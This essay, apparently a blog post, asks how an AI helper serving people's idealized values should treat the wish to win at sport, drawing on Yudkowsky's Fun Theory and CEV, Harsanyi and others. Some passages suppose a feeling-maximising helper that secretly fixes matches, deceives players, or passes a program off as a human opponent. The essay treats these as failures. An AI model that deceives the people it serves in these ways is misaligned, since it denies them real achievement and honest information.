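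Habryka's main argument is that rulers do many terrible things, such as crushing rivals and buying off cronies, to avoid losing power. A leader secure in power would have little reason to do them. Habryka grants that Putin probably loves adoration and respect, but says neither requires his admirers to suffer.

Thane Ruthenis replies in the comments that many people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and get a different kick from terrorising people than from being admired. Another commenter has met people like this who won scholarships for "leadership potential" and boast of being "cold-blooded killers" in business and amateur sport. A third suggests that such people want an enjoyable feeling, which they might get without a victim. Habryka doubts this, because by the same reasoning almost any wish could turn out to be a wish for a feeling.

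Commenters on the other post disagree about whether power goes to cruel people. One argues that the way to the top offers many chances to gain by hurting someone, so kind people fall behind. Another compares this to baseball, where players have to run to get on base, but those who love running have little advantage because they also need to practise hitting and fielding. By the same reasoning, politicians who enjoy hurting rivals may waste effort on it and lose allies, while those who only want to win will do it when it helps. Habryka is more than 90 per cent confident that Putin's extrapolated values would not include wanting victims to terrorise on a large scale. A commenter on the other post puts the risk of getting an all-powerful ruler with more sadism than empathy at about 10 per cent, though both numbers are guesses.

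Zach Stein-Perlman suggests the leader might never reflect, because people don't like changing their minds. Habryka finds this hard to believe of someone who could live for centuries and understands the value of intelligence. But another commenter points out that the leader could become much cleverer without examining his values, and might even lock them in.

Most of this debate is about cruelty, but a leader could lose every cruel wish and still want to be first. Adoration may not require anyone to suffer, but being the most adored person in the world requires everyone else to be adored less. Unless somebody filtered that wish out, a leader with enough power could make his position permanent. Everyone else would then be in a contest they hadn't entered and couldn't leave, with no later chance to win.

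## What a target built on idealized values should protect

Suppose the tennis player still wants to beat her friend after reflecting for as long as anyone could ask. An AI or institution that serves people's idealized values (a "helper" for short) then has to decide how to respond. It could arrange victories for her or give her a high rank without a match. It could protect fair contests between willing opponents without influencing the results. Or it could disregard her wish.

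### Victories and titles as gifts

A helper can't give both friends a real win on Saturday. It could favour one of them, say by bribing the other to serve badly, or it could deceive them both. Yudkowsky (2008) explains in *High Challenge* that such gifts are flawed because a runner in a race wants real opponents and a real chance of losing. For that chance to be real, no powerful outsider can have picked the winner, though physics may still determine the result. If the tennis player learned that a helper had picked her, she would find that she had the score she wanted but not a real win.

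The essay is part of Yudkowsky's Fun Theory, which, according to LessWrong's *Fun theory*, is about how people could enjoy life once all their needs are easy to satisfy. The essay starts from the prediction that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games. Games take effort, so other programs will help players through the difficult parts. But it is wasteful for one programmer to make a game harder and another to make it easier, so somebody will make it easy from the start. In the end, the player will stare forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN".

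Yudkowsky concludes that people need games that are fun to play "and not just to win". But he thinks that if a woman had worked for twenty years on a cure for cancer and an alien offered her one for thirty dollars, she should take it, because the patients need the cure more than she needs the challenge. So a helper should provide a cure even if someone is still working on one, but it shouldn't hand players a win in a game.

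Even offering someone an unearned trophy may do harm. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) warns that a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to people who always refuse to take it. This seems too strong, since chess players still enjoy the game while carrying phones that could beat the world champion. But they do need to trust that their opponents aren't using theirs, so a helper that offered to fix matches in secret could spoil a tennis club even if it never fixed one.

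Giving people rank directly has a similar problem. A title is worth having mostly because people believe its holder won it, so a helper that handed out titles would soon make them worthless. A player who wanted only the top line on the honours board might be satisfied for a while, but that line has room for one name, so the helper would have to disappoint everyone else who wanted it.

A better idea is to have more titles that people can really win. In *Dunbar's Function* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people now compare themselves with far too many others. He cites a survey in which Harvard students preferred earning $50,000 while their peers earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 while their peers earned $200,000. He thinks it would be easier to be the best at something important in a group the size of a hunter-gatherer band.

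Splitting a league of 10,000 tennis players into 200 clubs of 50 raises the number of champions from one to 200, and each champion still has to beat other players. But this leaves 9,800 players without a title, and some champions will start to wonder how they compare with players at other clubs. Inventing new sports also helps only up to a point. Yudkowsky notes that it would be easier to become the best at playing tennis with a football, but that this seems rather artificial.

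### Adding up the payoffs

In the invented payoffs for the tennis match, the winner gets 8, the loser gets 2, and each gets 4 if they don't play. The economist John Harsanyi argues for adding such numbers in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. He assumes that each person's preferences, and those of anyone making a moral judgement, are consistent enough to represent with numbers. He also assumes that if somebody prefers one outcome and nobody prefers the other, the moral judge should prefer the first outcome too.

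The judge must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. If the judge also treats people alike, the weights are equal. Earlier utilitarians took for granted that utilities should be added, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for doing so.

| Outcome | Player | Friend | Total |
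|---|---|---|---|
| She wins an honest match | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| He wins an honest match | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| They don't play | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Each falsely believes they won | 8 | 8 | 16 |

If we leave out the last row for now, a helper that maximised the total would have reason to make sure they could play, but not to care who won. Someone who counted the worse-off player double would be indifferent about whether they played on a single Saturday, since 8 + 2 × 2 and 4 + 2 × 4 both equal 12. But over a season in which each player won half the matches, both would average 5, and the double-weighted total of 15 would favour tennis.

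The helper's indifference to the result depends on both players caring about it equally. Suppose the friend is a bad loser, and losing makes him worse off by 6 instead of 3. The match's combined value to the two players is still 10 when he wins but only 7 when she does, so the helper would want him to win every week. But if it fixed the matches, he wouldn't get the victory he wanted and she wouldn't get a contest. A fixed match might give them only exercise, worth say 3 each, and they would do better to stay at home.

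That reply works only if the numbers measure whether people get what they want. If they measure how people feel, the helper should secretly fix the matches. It would do even better by that measure if it had each friend play a convincing copy of the other that always narrowly loses, much like Borge's sporting version of the experience machine. Both friends would be delighted, and the total would be 16, higher than any honest match can produce.

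In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi says that people may want to accomplish something, such as winning a game, and not merely feel pleased. He thinks they don't want to live in a "fool's paradise", even one they could never tell from the real thing. He also points out that fans enjoy their team's victory because they already wanted the team to win. It would therefore be odd for a helper to supply the pleasure and ignore that wish.

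Harsanyi is less definite about how much a pleasure should count if it rests on a mistake. He leaves this to the person's informed preferences, which he presumes would give such a pleasure less weight. In the tennis example, if each deceived player's 8 counted at 70 per cent, the total would be 11.2, still more than the total for an honest match. Deception has the lower total only if the players would discount their false victories by more than 37.5 per cent. Most players would probably be furious at the deception and discount those victories by much more than that.

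A helper could also disregard the wish to win. Fredericks makes the best case for this, citing research that links competition to anxiety, damaged relationships and cheating among students. She argues that the intrinsic value of sport can't lie in exclusionary desires, because only some athletes have them. But some matches may be valuable partly because both players badly want to win, even if others are valuable without that desire.

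A helper can safely disregard the wish to win when it adds up the value of the match. The winner's gain of 3 and the loser's loss of 3 cancel out, and each player still gets 5 from playing, so the total is 10 either way. But removing the wish might make the match too dull to be worth playing, because the match depends on both players wanting to win. *31 Laws of Fun* advises people to try changing the environment before they change minds, and this seems a good example of why.

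### Conflicting wishes in CEV

Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion without adding up payoffs. CEV would act on people's extrapolated wishes only where they agree. He observes that the wishes of two peoples who hate each other conflict, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, "add up instead of cancelling out". The tennis players' wishes for a match add up in this way, so an AI following CEV would have a reason to keep the courts open. It would have no reason to choose the winner, because the players' wishes about the result cancel out.

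A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, says that an AI should leave alone whatever people don't agree on. Nearly everyone would want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. The same page considers two people who want different juices from a helper who can carry only one kind. If they don't both like any one juice, it suggests using a method such as a coin flip. That would be absurd for the tennis match, because the players both want to decide who wins by playing.

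Yudkowsky wants the AI to be slow to promote things and quick to listen to objections. He imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would probably justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake. Likewise, if people would probably still love contests after reflection, that is enough reason to protect tennis clubs, but not to enrol everyone in one.

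The same caution could work against tennis if our distant selves found competition horrifying. But Yudkowsky would require more agreement for a veto that rules out a wider range of futures, and a ban on all contests would rule out many. Strong feelings count too. Arbital argues that a small number of animal-rights activists should be able to protect animals under CEV, since hardly anyone would gain much from hurting them. Keen tennis players might get the same protection if hardly anyone would gain much from a ban.

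Yudkowsky also suggests that the AI should set a few stable background rules and not "optimize every detail of individual lives". This fits contests well, because players need rules that stay the same whoever is winning. However, he was still revising the essay, and within days he decided that these suggestions were guesses about what would make a nice place to live and didn't belong in the AI's starting instructions. They would apply only if people's extrapolated wishes favoured them.

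Harsanyi adds that people value choosing for themselves, which is another reason for restraint. Suppose the helper works out that badminton would be worth 11 to the two friends and tennis only 10. If choosing freely is worth at least 1 to them, leaving them to play tennis is just as acceptable as making them play badminton.

The part of CEV about being "more the people we wished we were" looks like a bigger threat to the wish to win. Yudkowsky would have the AI check whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before asking what that volition favours. The tennis player would include her wish to win, while a man who was ashamed of his ambition at work might leave it out. If people wished they were saints, perhaps nobody would include it. But Yudkowsky's list of what he values in human nature includes fun, naughtiness and "juvenile mischief" as well as compassion. Winning isn't on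 the list, but enjoying it would fit with the rest.

### Filtering out ill will

Some people might still want their rivals to suffer after learning all the facts and thinking carefully. Harsanyi would give no weight to such wishes, or to any others that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even when they belong to what he calls a person's true preferences. He argues that our duties to others rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt somebody else out of spite.

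Without an exclusion like this, adding up payoffs can give ugly results. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) describes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In one case, a government takes money from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. In another, it lets the second person torture the first for pleasure. If the gains and losses are the same size, anyone who looks only at utilities has to rank the two cases equally. Similarly, two Saturday games could each give the winner a payoff of 8 and the loser a payoff of 2, even if the winner enjoys having won in one and enjoys his friend's misery in the other.

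The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that real sadists never want their pleasures enough to outweigh the harm to their victims. Chang answers that enough people with ordinary hatreds could together outweigh it. This is plausible in sport. If 50,000 spectators each gained 0.01 from seeing one player humiliated, they would add 500 to the total.

Harsanyi's filter need not remove the wish to win as well, even if Fredericks is right that wanting to win is functionally equivalent to wanting the opponent to lose, because wanting someone to lose is different from wanting him to suffer. The tennis player would be just as pleased to beat a friend who took defeat cheerfully, whereas a malicious player would feel cheated. She does want her friend to care about the result, since otherwise he won't run for her drop shots, so he will probably be disappointed if he loses. She accepts his disappointment for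 the sake of the match, as he accepts hers.

Harsanyi gives winning a game as an ordinary example of something people want, which suggests he saw nothing antisocial in it. But he doesn't offer a formal test for which interests are legitimate, and says a satisfactory theory of this would be a major step forward.

Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, would try to clean up a "dirty" preference by asking what lies behind it before discarding it or appealing to other people's rights. A man who says he wants to see his rival humiliated may have put up with the rival's mockery for years and mainly want some respect. A helper could address that without humiliating anyone. Nguyen did something similar when he got out a board game for his aggressive guest. The danger is that a helper could claim to find a nice wish underneath any nasty one. The tennis player's wish to win needs little laundering,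 because even if it comes down to wanting to finish ahead, it doesn't require her friend to suffer.

A few people with truly cruel wishes could do a lot of damage if an AI bargained with everyone on equal terms. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the problem. Suppose that if the bargaining fails, a random person becomes dictator. One person in a hundred wants to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. If heaven is worth 1, everybody else can expect:

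0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the cruel minority could demand almost the whole future in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should start bargaining from that point. People who only want to win are much less dangerous, since they need their opponents to keep playing.

Neither Harsanyi's proposal nor Goodin's gives much protection against someone who bears nobody ill will but wants to be the most admired person in the world forever. Protecting fair contests would help more. He could try to win people's admiration, but they could refuse to take part, and somebody else could overtake him the next year.

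### Machine opponents, unwanted opponents and enhanced opponents

Suppose each friend plays a machine instead, and both know it. If each has a chance p of winning, and the payoffs stay the same, their total is:

2 × (2 + 6p) = 4 + 12p

At even odds the total is 10, the same as for a match between the two friends. If the helper makes the machines a bit weaker, so that the friends win two matches out of three, the total rises to 12. If the machines always lose, it reaches 16. That outcome is like the "YOU WIN" screen, except that nobody has lied to the friends. The formula goes wrong because it treats playing as equally enjoyable, and winning as equally valuable, however easy the match is.

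So honesty isn't enough, but a machine with limited strength can still be a proper opponent. Shin Jinseo still had to find a way to win when he started with two extra stones against KataGo. A machine that blunders whenever the player falls behind is different, because it in effect determines the winner. Programs that adjust their strength between games fall between these two cases. If a program always matched the player's rating, she would keep winning about half her games, and only its level would show her that she was improving. That seems fine if she can see the level. A helper designed only to make her feel good would have reason to hide the level, and to pass the program off as a person, since people enjoy a game more when they think their opponent is human.

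Protecting contests between willing opponents doesn't help a player nobody wants to play. Perhaps he gloats so much that his opponents get only 3 from playing instead of 5. At even odds, they then expect 3 from a match and 4 from staying at home, so they stay at home. A helper could tell him why, or find him someone who doesn't mind gloating. It shouldn't force anyone to play him, because an unwilling opponent is unlikely to try very hard.

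It would be worse if the other members avoided him out of prejudice. Chang discusses Bernard Williams's example of a majority who find even the presence of a small minority disagreeable, and argues that satisfying such preferences shouldn't count as a benefit. A club that agreed with Chang still couldn't make its members enjoy a friendly match with this man, but it could let him enter the championship, where anyone who refused to play him would forfeit.

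Enhancement could end close contests even among people who like each other. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky remarks that runners race on legs they didn't design, so a race between robot cars would be a purer contest between their designers. One commenter objected that the designers didn't design their brains either. The commenter argued that if people began redesigning their brains, they would either all end up the same, which would make contests dull, or keep and perhaps increase their initial advantages. Yudkowsky replied that he had said "purer", not "pure", but that doesn't really address the worry.

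Players can sometimes restore a challenge by giving something up. The blog Educated Guesswork discusses climbers who went up Everest without bottled oxygen after the ordinary ascent had become easier, and it considers the 1980 solo climb much more like the first ascent in 1953 than unlike it. Tennis players could similarly form leagues for people without enhancements, for as long as enough of them wanted to join. *31 Laws of Fun* recommends keeping vastly superior minds out of human competition, and a helper could at least keep itself out.

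Suppose, though, that the friend chooses an enhancement and the tennis player doesn't. The helper has no good reason to stop him, and it could easily find her another opponent at her level, but she wanted to beat him in particular. He could start her three games ahead in every set, and they would have to play for a few Saturdays to find out whether either of them still cared who won.
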